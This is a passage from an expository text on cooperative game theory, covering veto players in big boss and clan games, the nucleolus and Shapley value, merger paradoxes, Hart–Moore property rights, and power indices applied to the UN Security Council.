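In a big boss game, the boss's Shapley value never exceeds its payoff in the nucleolus, which is v(N) − ½ΣMᵢ. By the third condition, when O arrives in the same queue, it adds at most v(N) minus the sum of Mᵢ over the users still to come. Each user arrives after O with probability 1/2, so the average of what O adds, which is its Shapley value, is at most v(N) − ½ΣMᵢ.

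The two are equal only if the third condition holds with equality for every coalition, so that each user adds Mᵢ no matter who else is there. The games that meet this condition are exactly the convex big boss games, and in them the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree for every player, as Muto and colleagues proved. For market entry, Brânzei and colleagues show that the game is convex exactly when it comes from a situation with one informant per market. Without the second informant, both rules give the entrepreneur 30 and the other two informants 5 and 25.

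| Game | Mᵢ of the weak players | Boss in the core | Boss in the nucleolus | Boss's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Additive | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Landlord, three workers | 2 each | 6 to 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Entrepreneur, three informants | 0 each | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Estate of 300 | 100 and 200 | 0 to 300 | 150 | 150 |
| O needs any three of four firms | 0 each | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

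In the last row, O adds something only if at least three firms are ahead of it in the queue, which happens in two of the five equally likely positions. The core still gives O everything, because O can do without any one firm. The gap between O's Shapley value and its core payoff grows with the number of firms. If O needs 98 out of 99, its Shapley value is only 0.02, yet the only stable division gives it the whole prize. The core depends on what a firm adds when it joins last, which is nothing in these games. The Shapley value also counts what the firm adds when it joins earlier and may be essential.

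### Projecting the Shapley value onto the core

The Shapley value gives weak players more but may be unstable. As a compromise, Guardiola and Meca consider only divisions in which every weak player i gets the same fraction ρ of Mᵢ, with ρ between 0 and 1. All of these divisions are in the core, and ρ = 1/2 gives the nucleolus. Guardiola and Meca choose the one closest to the Shapley value in Euclidean distance and call it the projected Shapley value.

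In one example, the boss makes 56 alone, 111 with the first weak player, 136 with the second and 140 with both. The first weak player therefore contributes 4 to the full group's total and the second contributes 29.

| | Boss | First weak player | Second weak player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 106.5 | 10.5 | 23 |
| Projected Shapley value (ρ = 0.93) | 109.23 | 3.73 | 27.04 |
| Nucleolus (ρ = 0.5) | 123.5 | 2 | 14.5 |

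The Shapley value is unstable because the first weak player gets 10.5 but adds only 4. The projection keeps the boss's payoff close to its Shapley value but moves money from one weak player to the other.

Guardiola and Meca prove that ρ is always at least 1/2, so no weak player gets less under the projection than under the nucleolus. If every weak player has a positive Mᵢ, ρ equals 1/2 exactly when the game is convex. Their proof uses the fact that the boss gains at least as much as any weak player when the players switch from the Shapley value to the nucleolus.

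A weak player can also gain when the nucleolus replaces the Shapley value. Suppose a service worth 1 needs O's network, a firm with a patent, and either of two retailers. The Shapley value gives O and the patent holder 5/12 each and the retailers 1/12 each. The nucleolus gives O and the patent holder 1/2 each and the retailers nothing. Although the patent holder also has a veto, this is still a big boss game, because neither retailer adds anything once the other is there.

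Calculating the Shapley value takes a long time with many players, so Guardiola and Meca also tried to predict ρ from the size of the game. They drew the boss's worth at random, let larger coalitions be worth more than smaller ones by random amounts up to a cap, and kept only the games that met the three conditions. The samples ranged from 75,000 games with three players to 275,000 with eleven. For each game they calculated ρ without the upper limit of 1. When the result exceeds 1, the projection gives every weak player the full Mᵢ and leaves the boss with the least the core allows.

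| Players, including the boss | Games in which weak players get the full Mᵢ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 9 | 78% |
| 11 | 89% |

They fit a log-normal curve and extrapolate to about 99% for fifteen players. They conclude that with more than fifteen players one can skip the calculation and give each weak player the full Mᵢ.

The trend depends heavily on how the games were drawn. If contributions simply add up, ρ is 1/2 for any number of players, so the conclusion cannot hold for all large big boss games. The third condition also limits the sum of the Mᵢ to v(N) − v({O}), so each Mᵢ tends to shrink as the number of players grows, and the Shapley value can more easily exceed it. Even the full Mᵢ may then be very little. In the substitutes case it is 0, so the projection cannot help A and B.

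### When weak players need one another

Many games with a single veto player fail the third condition. The earlier energy community of an aggregator, two producers and two consumers fails it once the fees are removed. The community makes 2 and loses 1 if any one user leaves, so the four users' contributions add up to 4, twice the amount available to divide. Bigi and colleagues note that their energy game belongs to the big boss class only in very peculiar situations, so the simple formulas for the core and nucleolus generally do not apply.

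Arin and Feltkamp (2005), in *Implementing with veto players*, call a game veto-rich if it has at least one veto player and the grand coalition can give every player at least what that player makes alone. They had proved in 1997 that the nucleolus of such a game is the only element of its kernel, a set of allocations that depends on comparisons between pairs of players. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, describe the kernel as a "supersolution" of the nucleolus, meaning a set that contains it.

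Two players i and j can be compared using the smallest surplus, x(S) − v(S), among all coalitions S that include i but not j. This is the least that i's side would have to give up to break with j. The corresponding amount for j is the smallest surplus among coalitions that include j but not i. When the core is non-empty and some player has a veto, an allocation x is in the kernel if the two amounts are equal for every pair.

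With a veto player the comparison becomes simple. A weak player i can make nothing without O, so the least i can give up is xᵢ. In balance, xᵢ must therefore equal the smallest surplus of any coalition that includes O but not i. Arin and Feltkamp's algorithm finds the nucleolus without the series of linear programs that other games may require. The balance condition leads to the following steps, for games in which no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition:

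1. For each coalition S that contains O, except the grand coalition, divide v(N) − v(S) by one more than the number of players outside S.
2. Find the coalition with the smallest result, and give that amount to each player outside it.
3. Repeat with the remaining players. For each coalition that still leaves out an unpaid player, first subtract what the paid players outside it get, and count only the unpaid ones when dividing.
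4. When all the weak players have their payoffs, O gets the rest.

The division in the first step comes from the balance condition. If k players outside S each get a, the surplus of S is v(N) − v(S) − ka. Setting this equal to a gives a = (v(N) − v(S))/(k + 1).

Arin and Feltkamp (2007), in *On monotonic core allocations for coalitional games with veto players*, use a four-player game that suits the method well. O is the only veto player, and the coalition of all four players has a value of 12.

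| Coalition | Worth | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 3 | 3⅓ | 3½ |
| O, A | 4 | 2⅔ | **3** | |
| O, B | 3 | 3 | 3½ | 3½ |
| O, C | 2 | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3½ |
| O, A, B | 8 | **2** | | |
| O, A, C | 5 | 3½ | 3½ | |
| O, B, C | 3 | 4½ | 4½ | 4½ |

In the first round the smallest number is 2, for the coalition that leaves out C, so C gets 2. In the second round the smallest number is 3, for the coalition of O and A, which leaves out B and C. C already has a payoff, so B gets 3. In the third round A gets 3½, which leaves 3½ for O. Each step allows only one payoff, so only one allocation is in balance.

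The nucleolus gives O, the only veto player in this game, 3½, which is no more than it gives A, who has no veto. O's Shapley value is about 5.08, so the ranking for big boss games can reverse when the third condition fails. The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale in the energy community. The smallest number there is 1/3, for coalitions that lack one producer and one consumer, so the nucleolus gives each user 1/3 and the aggregator 2/3. The aggregator's Shapley value is about 0.73.

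The number of coalitions doubles with each additional player, so the steps are quick only for small games or games whose structure lets one skip most coalitions.

### A larger total and a smaller payoff

The nucleolus can give a veto player less when the group produces more. Suppose a new machine raises the farm's harvest with three workers from 12 sacks to 13, but makes no difference with fewer workers. Each worker's Mᵢ rises from 2 to 3, and the game is still a big boss game. The extra sack is lost if any worker leaves, and the nucleolus gives each worker half a sack more. Together the workers gain 1½ sacks from a harvest that grew by only one, so the landlord's payoff falls from 9 sacks to 8½.

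Arin and Feltkamp's 2005 paper gives a starker example with five players. The veto player and any three of the other four make 8. If all five also make 8, the veto player gets all of it. If all five make 12, the veto player gets 4 and each of the others gets 2. The veto player would lose half of the original payoff when only the full group's total rises, and would have good reason to block the increase.

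In their 2007 paper, they look for rules that always pick a core allocation and never make a player worse off when coalitions containing that player become more valuable. The economist H. Peyton Young had shown in 1985 that no rule can do this for all games with a non-empty core. It is possible when there is a veto player, for example by dividing everything equally among the veto players, but then nobody else ever gets anything.

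Arin and Feltkamp also require that when a single coalition becomes more valuable, its members gain equally, except any member without whom the other players could already make more than that coalition did. They prove that only one rule meets this requirement and picks a core allocation. This serial rule cuts the total into slices and divides each slice equally among the players who can block it. Under it, the veto player's payoff in the five-player game rises from 8 to 8.8 instead of falling to 4. In the four-player game, O gets 6, and A, B and C get 3, 2 and 1.

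Some economists had favoured the per capita nucleolus, which divides each coalition's dissatisfaction by its number of members, because it shares any increase in v(N) equally. But Arin and Feltkamp show that it can lower a veto player's payoff when other coalitions containing that player also become more valuable. In their example, a coalition of the veto player O and any four of the five other players is worth 6, as is the grand coalition, so O gets 6. If the values of the grand coalition and two of these five-player coalitions rise to 8, O's payoff falls to 5.75.

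### Objections that others can answer

The core excludes a division if any coalition could profit by leaving, even if that coalition would itself fall apart at once. The bargaining set is less strict. An objection by one player against another is a coalition that includes the first but not the second, together with a split of its worth that makes all its members better off. The second player can answer with a coalition that excludes the first and whose worth is enough to give every member at least what they get now, and any member who was part of the objection at least what it offered them. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has an answer.

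In the three-player majority game, the core is empty, but the bargaining set contains the equal split. If A and B object to C by taking 1/2 each, C can answer by offering B the same 1/2 and keeping the other half.

*On the core and bargaining set of a veto game* (Bahel, 2016) describes the core for a family of veto games that includes both big boss games and clan games (where several players are each required), and proves that it coincides with the bargaining set, which is a more forgiving test. The reason is simple when no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition. If a division is outside the core, some coalition S that includes O can make more than its members get. At least one player outside S must have a positive payoff, or the members of S would already have all of v(N). O can object to that player through S, and the player cannot make a counter-objection, because every coalition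 without O makes 0.

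## When several players are each required

Any game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are called Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a set T is v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T. A player has a veto exactly when every set with a non-zero dividend includes that player.

A player i has a veto exactly when every set with a non-zero dividend includes i. A coalition's value is the sum of its own dividend and the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. If i has a veto, a coalition without i has value 0, and so does every smaller set inside it, so all their dividends are 0. Conversely, if every set with a non-zero dividend includes i, then a coalition without i contains only sets with dividend 0, so its value is 0.

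The dividend test works even without monotonicity. In the earlier game where A makes 1 alone but quarrels with B, the dividends are 1 for {A}, −1 for {A, B}, −1 for {O, A} and 2 for {O, A, B}. Only A belongs to all four sets, so only A has a veto, although all three players pass the shortcut test.

### Why nobody gets more than a veto player

If no coalition has a negative value, as in any monotonic game, no player has a larger Shapley value than a veto player. To compare a veto player O with any other player j, we can pair each ordering of the players with the ordering in which O and j swap places. S is the set of players before both of them, and R is the set of players between them.

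| | O adds | j adds |
|---|---|---|
| O arrives before j | v(S ∪ {O}) | v(S ∪ R ∪ {O, j}) − v(S ∪ R ∪ {O}) |
| j arrives before O | v(S ∪ R ∪ {O, j}) | 0 |

Over the two queues, O adds v(S ∪ {O}) + v(S ∪ R ∪ {O}) more than j. This difference is never negative, and it is zero for every pair of queues only if j also has a veto, so a player without a veto always gets strictly less than O. This need not hold for the nucleolus, as Arin and Feltkamp's four-player game showed.

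Van den Brink and Gilles (1996), in *Axiomatizations of the Conjunctive Permission Value for Games with Permission Structures*, turned this comparison into a condition on rules for dividing gains. It requires that in a monotonic game, a necessary player, meaning a veto player, gets at least as much as anyone else. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, explain that this can replace the condition in Shapley's theorem that interchangeable players get the same. In the unanimity game of a set T, every member of T has a veto, so each must get at least as much as the others, which makes their payoffs equal. Everyone else gets 0. Adding up the unanimity games then gives the Shapley value.

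Béal and Navarro (2020), in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies*, require even less, only that two veto players get the same payoff. A coalition with only one of them makes 0, so two veto players are always interchangeable, and this condition is therefore weaker than equal treatment of all interchangeable players. Together with Shapley's other three conditions, it still singles out the Shapley value.

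If veto players need only get payoffs of the same sign (all positive, all negative or all zero), Béal and Navarro prove that the possible rules are the positively weighted Shapley values, which assign each player a fixed positive weight and split each dividend in proportion to the weights. The weights have to be fixed because otherwise two veto players could get payoffs of opposite signs. Suppose a rule gives i 2/3 and j 1/3 in the unanimity game of {i, j}, but gives them 1/4 each in the unanimity game of a larger set. Subtracting twice the larger set's game from the smaller one's gives a game in which both players have a veto, but i gets 1/6 and j gets −1/6. Since the fixed weights can differ between players, the other three conditions do not imply an equal split among veto players.

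### Clan games

Potters, Poos and colleagues (1989), in *Clan games*, extended big boss games to cases in which a coalition needs every member of a group, which they called the clan. In the version that Quant, Borm and colleagues (2003), in *Compromise Stable TU-Games*, use, a clan game meets these conditions:

- No coalition has a negative value, and no player's contribution Mᵢ is negative.
- A coalition that lacks any member of the clan makes 0.
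- For every coalition S that contains the whole clan, v(N) − v(S) is at least the sum of Mᵢ over the players outside S.

A big boss game is a clan game whose clan has one member. In the core of a clan game, every player gets at least 0, no player i outside the clan gets more than Mᵢ, and the clan members can split the rest in any way.

*A New Characterization of the Pre-Kernel for TU Games*, by Hou, Driessen and colleagues, derives the nucleolus for a clan with two or more members. Each clan member gets the same amount λ, and each other player i gets the smaller of Mᵢ/2 and λ, where λ is set so that the payoffs add up to v(N).

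Suppose a service needs O's network and P's patent, and a retailer R can increase the service's sales. All three together make 100. The table shows what happens if O and P can make 60 without R, and if they can make only 10.

| | O and P make 60 without R | O and P make 10 without R |
|---|---|---|
| R's contribution, Mᵢ | 40 | 90 |
| R's payoff in the core | 0 to 40 | 0 to 90 |
| Nucleolus (O, P, R) | 40, 40, 20 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ |
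| Shapley value (O, P, R) | 43⅓, 43⅓, 13⅓ | 35, 35, 30 |

If O and P make 60 without R, R gets half of its contribution, as it would from a single boss. If they make only 10, half of R's contribution would be 45, which is more than an equal share of the total, so the nucleolus gives all three the same payoff. The cap of λ comes from comparing what each side loses in a break. If O breaks with R without P, O loses its whole payoff because it makes 0 alone, whereas a single boss can make something without R. If O and P break with R together, the pair loses 90 minus R's payoff in the second case. The nucleolus balances the smaller of these losses against R's own payoff, so R never gets more than O.

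Quant and colleagues show that this division follows the Talmud's rule for an estate. O and P each claim all 100, because nothing is possible without them, and R claims its contribution. Everyone gets the same amount until someone has half their claim. The earlier Talmud example with an estate of 200 is also a clan game, with the two larger claimants as the clan.

### Merging can weaken veto players

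Suppose O and P merge into one company. If they can make 60 without R, the nucleolus gives the company 80, the same total O and P got separately. If they can make only 10, the nucleolus gives the company 55, down from 66⅔. Their combined Shapley value falls in both cases, from 86⅔ to 80 in the first and from 70 to 55 in the second.

The effect is clearest in the complements case, where O, A and B are all required and each gets 1/3. If A and B merge, two required players remain and each gets 1/2, so the combined share of A and B falls from 2/3 to 1/2. John Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox. If k of n required players merge, their combined share falls from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1), unless all n merge. For example, if five of ten merge, their share falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

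In the substitutes case, the same merger raises the users' joint Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2, because O can no longer play A off against B. O would also gain by merging with either user.

| Joint Shapley value | Substitutes | Additive | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, separate | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A and B, merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| O and A, separate | 5/6 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| O and A, merged | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

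Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a general condition for when a merger raises the merging players' joint payoff. Two players are complementary if they add more together than the sum of what each would add without the other. Merging raises a pair's joint payoff if the other players make the two less complementary, and lowers it if the other players make them more complementary. Without O, A and B produce nothing, together or separately. With O, they add 1 less together than the sum of their separate contributions in the substitutes case, the same amount in the additive case and 1 more in the complements case.

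Segal also splits a merger of A and B into exclusion and inclusion. Under exclusion, A can stop others from using B's resource but cannot use it without B. Under inclusion, A can use B's resource but cannot stop others from using it. In the substitutes case, the whole gain comes from exclusion. O could previously turn to B instead of A but now needs A's consent, so A gains a veto. In the complements case, exclusion changes nothing because O already needed A. A and B lose from inclusion because A now brings B's resource, so O needs one fewer player's consent.

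The paradox is awkward because A alone has the same power to block everything in the complements case as A and B together. Béal and Navarro prove that no rule can give the same total to every group with this power and also distribute exactly v(N). If A's payoff must equal the joint payoff of A and B, then B gets nothing. The same reasoning applies to every player, so nobody gets anything.

Counting a merged player as two people removes the loss in the complements case. If the merged firm has weight 2 and O has weight 1, the weighted Shapley value gives the firm 2/3, as before the merger. In the substitutes case, the firm also gets 2/3, which is double the users' original total and makes that merger far more profitable. The weights therefore cannot make both mergers neutral.

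### Who should own the asset

People also have less reason to invest before they bargain if they expect to share the gains with many veto players. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use this effect to study who should own the assets that other people need for their work.

Their introductory example involves a yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who would pay for gourmet meals at sea. The chef can learn a cuisine at a cost of 100, which makes the service worth 240 to the tycoon. The skill has no other use, nobody else wants the service, and the skipper is easy to replace. The parties cannot write a detailed contract in advance, so they bargain after the chef has paid for the training.

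If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 that training costs, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns it, the chef needs only the tycoon's consent, gets 120 and trains. The chef would also train if the chef owned it. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on a skill that adds 240. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper needs the consent of both the chef and the tycoon and gets only 80. Only the tycoon's ownership then gives both the chef and the skipper 120, even though the tycoon invests nothing.

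The tycoon is the best owner because the others already need the tycoon, so ownership creates no new veto. If the skipper owned the yacht, the skipper would gain a veto as well. Hart and Moore call an agent indispensable to an asset if, without that agent, the asset adds nothing to the return on other people's investments. They prove that an indispensable agent should own the asset. Coalitions without the agent lose nothing by losing the asset, and coalitions with the agent can always use it.

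They also prove that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. If the chef and the skipper own the yacht jointly and each can forbid its use, each gets 80 from their own investment. Making the chef the sole owner raises the chef's return to 120 and leaves the skipper's at 80. The skipper's veto therefore discourages the chef from investing without encouraging anyone else to invest.

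Both results depend on how Hart and Moore set up the model:

- People invest in their own skills, so an investment raises only the value of coalitions that include the investor.
- The return on an investment never falls when more people or assets join the coalition.
- People bargain without cost once they have invested, and split the gains by the Shapley value. Hart and Moore say their main ideas also hold for several other ways of dividing the gains.

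Joint ownership can be better than sole ownership if people invest in the asset itself. Hart and Moore give the example of two people who build something together to sell. If one of them owns it, that person keeps the proceeds and the other has no reason to work, so giving both a veto over the sale may be better. Ownership stops mattering if everyone is indispensable to every asset, because only the grand coalition can then use any of them productively.

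De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, object that Hart and Moore's conclusions can fail if taking another job ends the negotiation. The conclusions hold if people can work elsewhere while they negotiate.

Suppose a chef and a customer make 300 together, or 540 if the chef trains at a cost of 100. A chef with no other job gets half, which is 150 or 270, so training brings 120, more than it costs. Suppose instead that the chef owns the yacht and could use it to earn 280 elsewhere untrained or 310 trained. If the chef can earn this during the negotiation, the chef's payoff rises to 290 or 425, and training brings 135. If the chef must leave for good to earn it, the other job affects the chef's payoff only if it pays more than half of the joint total. It does here, so the customer matches that pay and no more. The chef gets 280 or 310 and training brings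 only 30, so the chef is richer than without the yacht but does not train.

De Meza and Lockwood (2004) find in *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* that this reversal need not occur if part of a non-owner's investment stays with the asset when the parties separate. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) argues that the model can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Employees rarely own the assets they work with, but the model would favour separate ownership of each asset to suit individual incentives.

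### Vetoes in a hierarchy

Some players can veto only the actions of particular players. Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, model an organisation in which each player needs permission from all their superiors. A coalition can use only those members whose superiors all belong to it, so its value in the new game is the value of those members in the original game.

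In one example, a seller values an object at $10, and two buyers value it at $20 and $30. Suppose the seller has the use of the object but the first buyer holds the property rights, so the seller needs that buyer's permission to sell.

| Shapley value | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the need for permission | $21.67 | $1.67 | $6.67 |
| With the first buyer's permission required | $13.33 | $13.33 | $3.33 |

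Dividends explain the change. Gilles and colleagues prove that each set's dividend passes to the set formed by adding all its members' superiors. The seller alone has a dividend of $10, the seller and first buyer have another $10, the seller and second buyer have $20, and all three have −$10. Adding the first buyer to every set leaves $20 for the seller and first buyer and $10 for all three. The first buyer now belongs to every set with a non-zero dividend and so has a veto. The result is a clan game in which only the second buyer is optional.

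Managers who produce nothing can collect a large share in this way. In another of their examples, two workers make 1 each alone and 5 together, so each gets 2½ without a hierarchy. If one worker has two superiors and the other has three, with the same leader at the top of both chains, the leader gets 1.08. The worker with two superiors gets 0.83 and the other gets 0.75. The four superiors together get 3.42 of the 5, and each gets at least as much as any worker below them.

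Any monotonic game is also stable if everyone else needs a single leader's permission, because the leader then has a veto. The three-player majority game normally has an empty core. If B and C need A's permission, they can no longer win without A, and the only allocation in the core gives A the whole prize.

Gilles and colleagues contrast their rule with one that requires permission from only one immediate superior. Suppose a worker who produces a value of 1 has two managers, both of whom report to the same leader. If the worker needs both managers' permission, all four players have a veto and each gets 1/4. If either manager's permission is enough, at least one manager is still needed, but neither has a veto. The worker and the leader then get 5/12 each, and the managers' total falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

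## Measuring a veto with power indices

A power index measures how much a voting rule favours some members over others, even in a body that has no prize to divide. It gives each member a number that depends only on the rule. One such index, the Shapley value of a simple game, gives the five permanent members of the Security Council together 98% of the voting power. Another widely used index gives them 83%.

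### Counting swings

The usual indices all count swings. Player i has a swing in a winning coalition S if S would lose without i. Let n be the number of players, W the number of winning coalitions and ηᵢ the number of swings that i has. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one, so 2ⁿ − W of them lose.

| Measure | Formula for player i | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | Σ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!, summed over the coalitions in which i has a swing, where s is the coalition's size | Share of all orders in which i's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one |
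| Banzhaf index, normalised | ηᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼ | i's share of everyone's swings |
| Banzhaf index, absolute | ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | Chance that i's vote decides the outcome if all the others toss coins |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | ηᵢ / W | Share of winning coalitions that i could defeat by leaving |
| Coleman's power to initiate action | ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − W) | Share of losing coalitions that i could make win by joining |

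In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed the Shapley value as a tool for designing legislatures, because the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers never intended. They applied it to the United States Congress, among other cases. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) described the index as a voter's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition. Shapley and Shubik also found that when a law needs the approval of several bodies, making it easier to block the law within one body increases that body's share of the total power, so a veto within one chamber strengthens that chamber against the others.

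*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the Banzhaf index to 1946, when Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist interested in the new United Nations, measured a voter's power by the chance of ending up on the winning side when everyone else votes at random. If that chance is r, the absolute Banzhaf index equals 2r − 1. Few people noticed his work, and in 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same approach during a dispute over weighted voting in the United States.

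Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated the power to block a decision from the power to bring one about. He counted each set of voters once, whatever order they join in. For any given voting rule, both measures are proportional to the Banzhaf index, as *Voting in the European Union* points out, so they give the same ratio between two members' power. They also show how hard it is to block or pass a decision under that rule.

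Every winning coalition becomes losing when a veto player leaves, so the player's number of swings ηᵢ equals the number of winning coalitions W, and Coleman's power to prevent action is 1. Conversely, a player whose power to prevent action is 1 has a swing in every winning coalition and is therefore a veto player. A veto player's power to initiate action ranges from 1/(2ⁿ − 1), when an n-player body requires unanimity, to 1 for a dictator.

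A committee of three shows why the choice of measure matters:

| Each member's score | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Veto players | none | all three |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index, normalised | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index, absolute | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Power to prevent action | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power to initiate action | 1/2 | 1/7 |

Members' scores on the Shapley–Shubik index always add up to 1, as do their scores on the normalised Banzhaf index, so the scores can be the same in a committee where everyone has a veto as in one where nobody does. Felsenthal and Machover make this objection to the Shapley–Shubik index. The absolute Banzhaf index is lower when everyone has a veto, because so few proposals pass that a single vote rarely matters.

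### The Security Council worked through

A Security Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes. Suppose for now that it also needs a yes from all five permanent members, as the UN Charter's wording suggests. A winning coalition then contains the five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones.

There are 210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848 ways to choose four or more elected members, so 848 coalitions win. Each permanent member has a swing in all of them. An elected member has a swing only if exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. The swings total 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. The normalised Banzhaf index is therefore 848/5,080 for a permanent member and 84/5,080 for an elected one.

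For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine the fifteen members joining in support of a resolution one at a time. An elected member is pivotal only in ninth place, with the five permanent members and three elected members ahead. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the members ahead and 6! for the members behind, out of 15! orders in all:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.001865.

The ten elected members together get 0.01865. The permanent members share the remaining 0.98135 equally, so each gets 0.1963.

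| | One permanent member | One elected member | All five permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.1963 | 0.0019 | 98.1% |
| Banzhaf index, normalised | 0.1669 | 0.0165 | 83.5% |
| Banzhaf index, absolute | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 0.099 | |
| Power to initiate action | 0.0266 | 0.0026 | |

The published figures agree. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, count the same 848 coalitions and the same swings, and obtain the same Banzhaf indices and powers to prevent action. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, use Boolean algebra to derive 848 swings for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. They note that the ten elected members together have slightly fewer swings than a single permanent member. *Induced Representations in Cooperative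 Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) gives Shapley–Shubik indices of 0.1963 and 0.0018 respectively. A permanent member's power to initiate is its 848 swings divided by the 32,768 − 848 = 31,920 losing coalitions, or 0.0266.

If all members voted by tossing coins, a resolution would pass only 2.6% of the time. A permanent member who voted no would always get the outcome it wanted, but one who voted yes would get it only 5.2% of the time. For an elected member, the figures would be 97.7% and 2.8%. An elected member who opposed a resolution would nearly always get the outcome it wanted, but its vote would seldom cause that outcome.

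### Dividing a prize or influencing a decision

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are often close. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a study of voting in the EU Council, notes that they can also behave quite differently, and the Security Council is a clear example.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives all the credit for each order of joining to its one pivotal member. An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members are among the first eight to join, which happens in 56 of every 3,003 orders, or 1.9%. In all other orders, the last permanent member to join is pivotal.

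The Banzhaf index instead counts every member whose departure would defeat the resolution. The five permanent members count in every winning coalition. In the 210 winning coalitions with only four elected members, about a quarter of the total, those four count too. A winning coalition therefore has 5.99 such members on average. Five of them are permanent, so the permanent members' combined share is 83.5%.

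The indices also weight coalitions differently. The Banzhaf index counts each winning coalition once, but the Shapley–Shubik index gives much more weight to the largest ones:

| Elected members voting yes | Winning coalitions | Share of a permanent member's Banzhaf index | Share of its Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 29.7% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 210 | 24.8% | 7.1% |
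| 7 | 120 | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| 8 | 45 | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.0% |

About a third of a permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index in the UN Security Council comes from the coalition of all fifteen members. A permanent member joins last in one of every fifteen orders, and its veto makes it decisive whenever it does.

In their 2004 history, Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, which they call P-power. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, which they call I-power. A peacekeeping resolution affects members who voted against it and countries that are not on the Council, so it is not a prize for the winners to divide. In their view, the Banzhaf index is right for the Council, and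 the Shapley–Shubik index suits cases such as the parliament dividing $100 million.

The Shapley–Shubik index can be interpreted as a measure of influence. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that it equals a member's chance of casting a decisive vote if all members share the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In this model some resolutions are popular with everyone and others with nobody, and about 16% pass instead of 2.6%. Felsenthal and Machover object that the model treats voters as clones, so it no longer describes the voting rule alone.

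They also reject Shapley and Shubik's claim that any scheme other than their index would lead to logical inconsistency. Shapley's proof covered all cooperative games and requires adding games together. The sum of two simple games can give a coalition a value of 2, so it may not be a simple game, and the proof does not carry over to simple games.

The choice of index can reverse a judgement about reform. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members, and a resolution needed seven votes. Junn (1972), in *La politique de l'amendement des articles 23 et 27 de la charte*, calculated that the expansion to ten elected members and nine votes lowered each elected member's Shapley–Shubik index from 0.00216 to 0.00186. Junn concluded that the expansion, which the smaller states had celebrated as a victory, was a step backwards. But each elected member's normalised Banzhaf index rose from 0.0159 (5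 of the 315 swings) to 0.0165, and its absolute Banzhaf index and power to prevent action also rose.

Coleman studied the Council as a whole and found that it was nearly immobilised from the start and that enlargement made this slightly worse. Before enlargement, 57 of 2,048 coalitions (2.8%) could pass a resolution, compared with 2.6% now. Felsenthal and Machover's 2014 paper corrects an arithmetical error in Coleman's later figure for the Council's power to act. Junn would have preferred a threshold of ten votes, which would have more than doubled an elected member's Shapley–Shubik index, to 0.0042, but reduced the share of winning coalitions to 1.9%.

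Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, adds a third comparison, using the Deegan–Packel index. This index counts only minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is needed, and divides the credit equally within each. In the Council these coalitions all have nine members. A permanent member belongs to all of them and gets 1/9, while an elected member belongs to four in ten and gets 4/90. A permanent member therefore has about 100 times the power of an elected one on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan–Packel index. Abe warns that critics of a voting rule have a reason to cite whichever index makes power look most concentrated, and supporters have a reason to cite whichever makes it look least concentrated.

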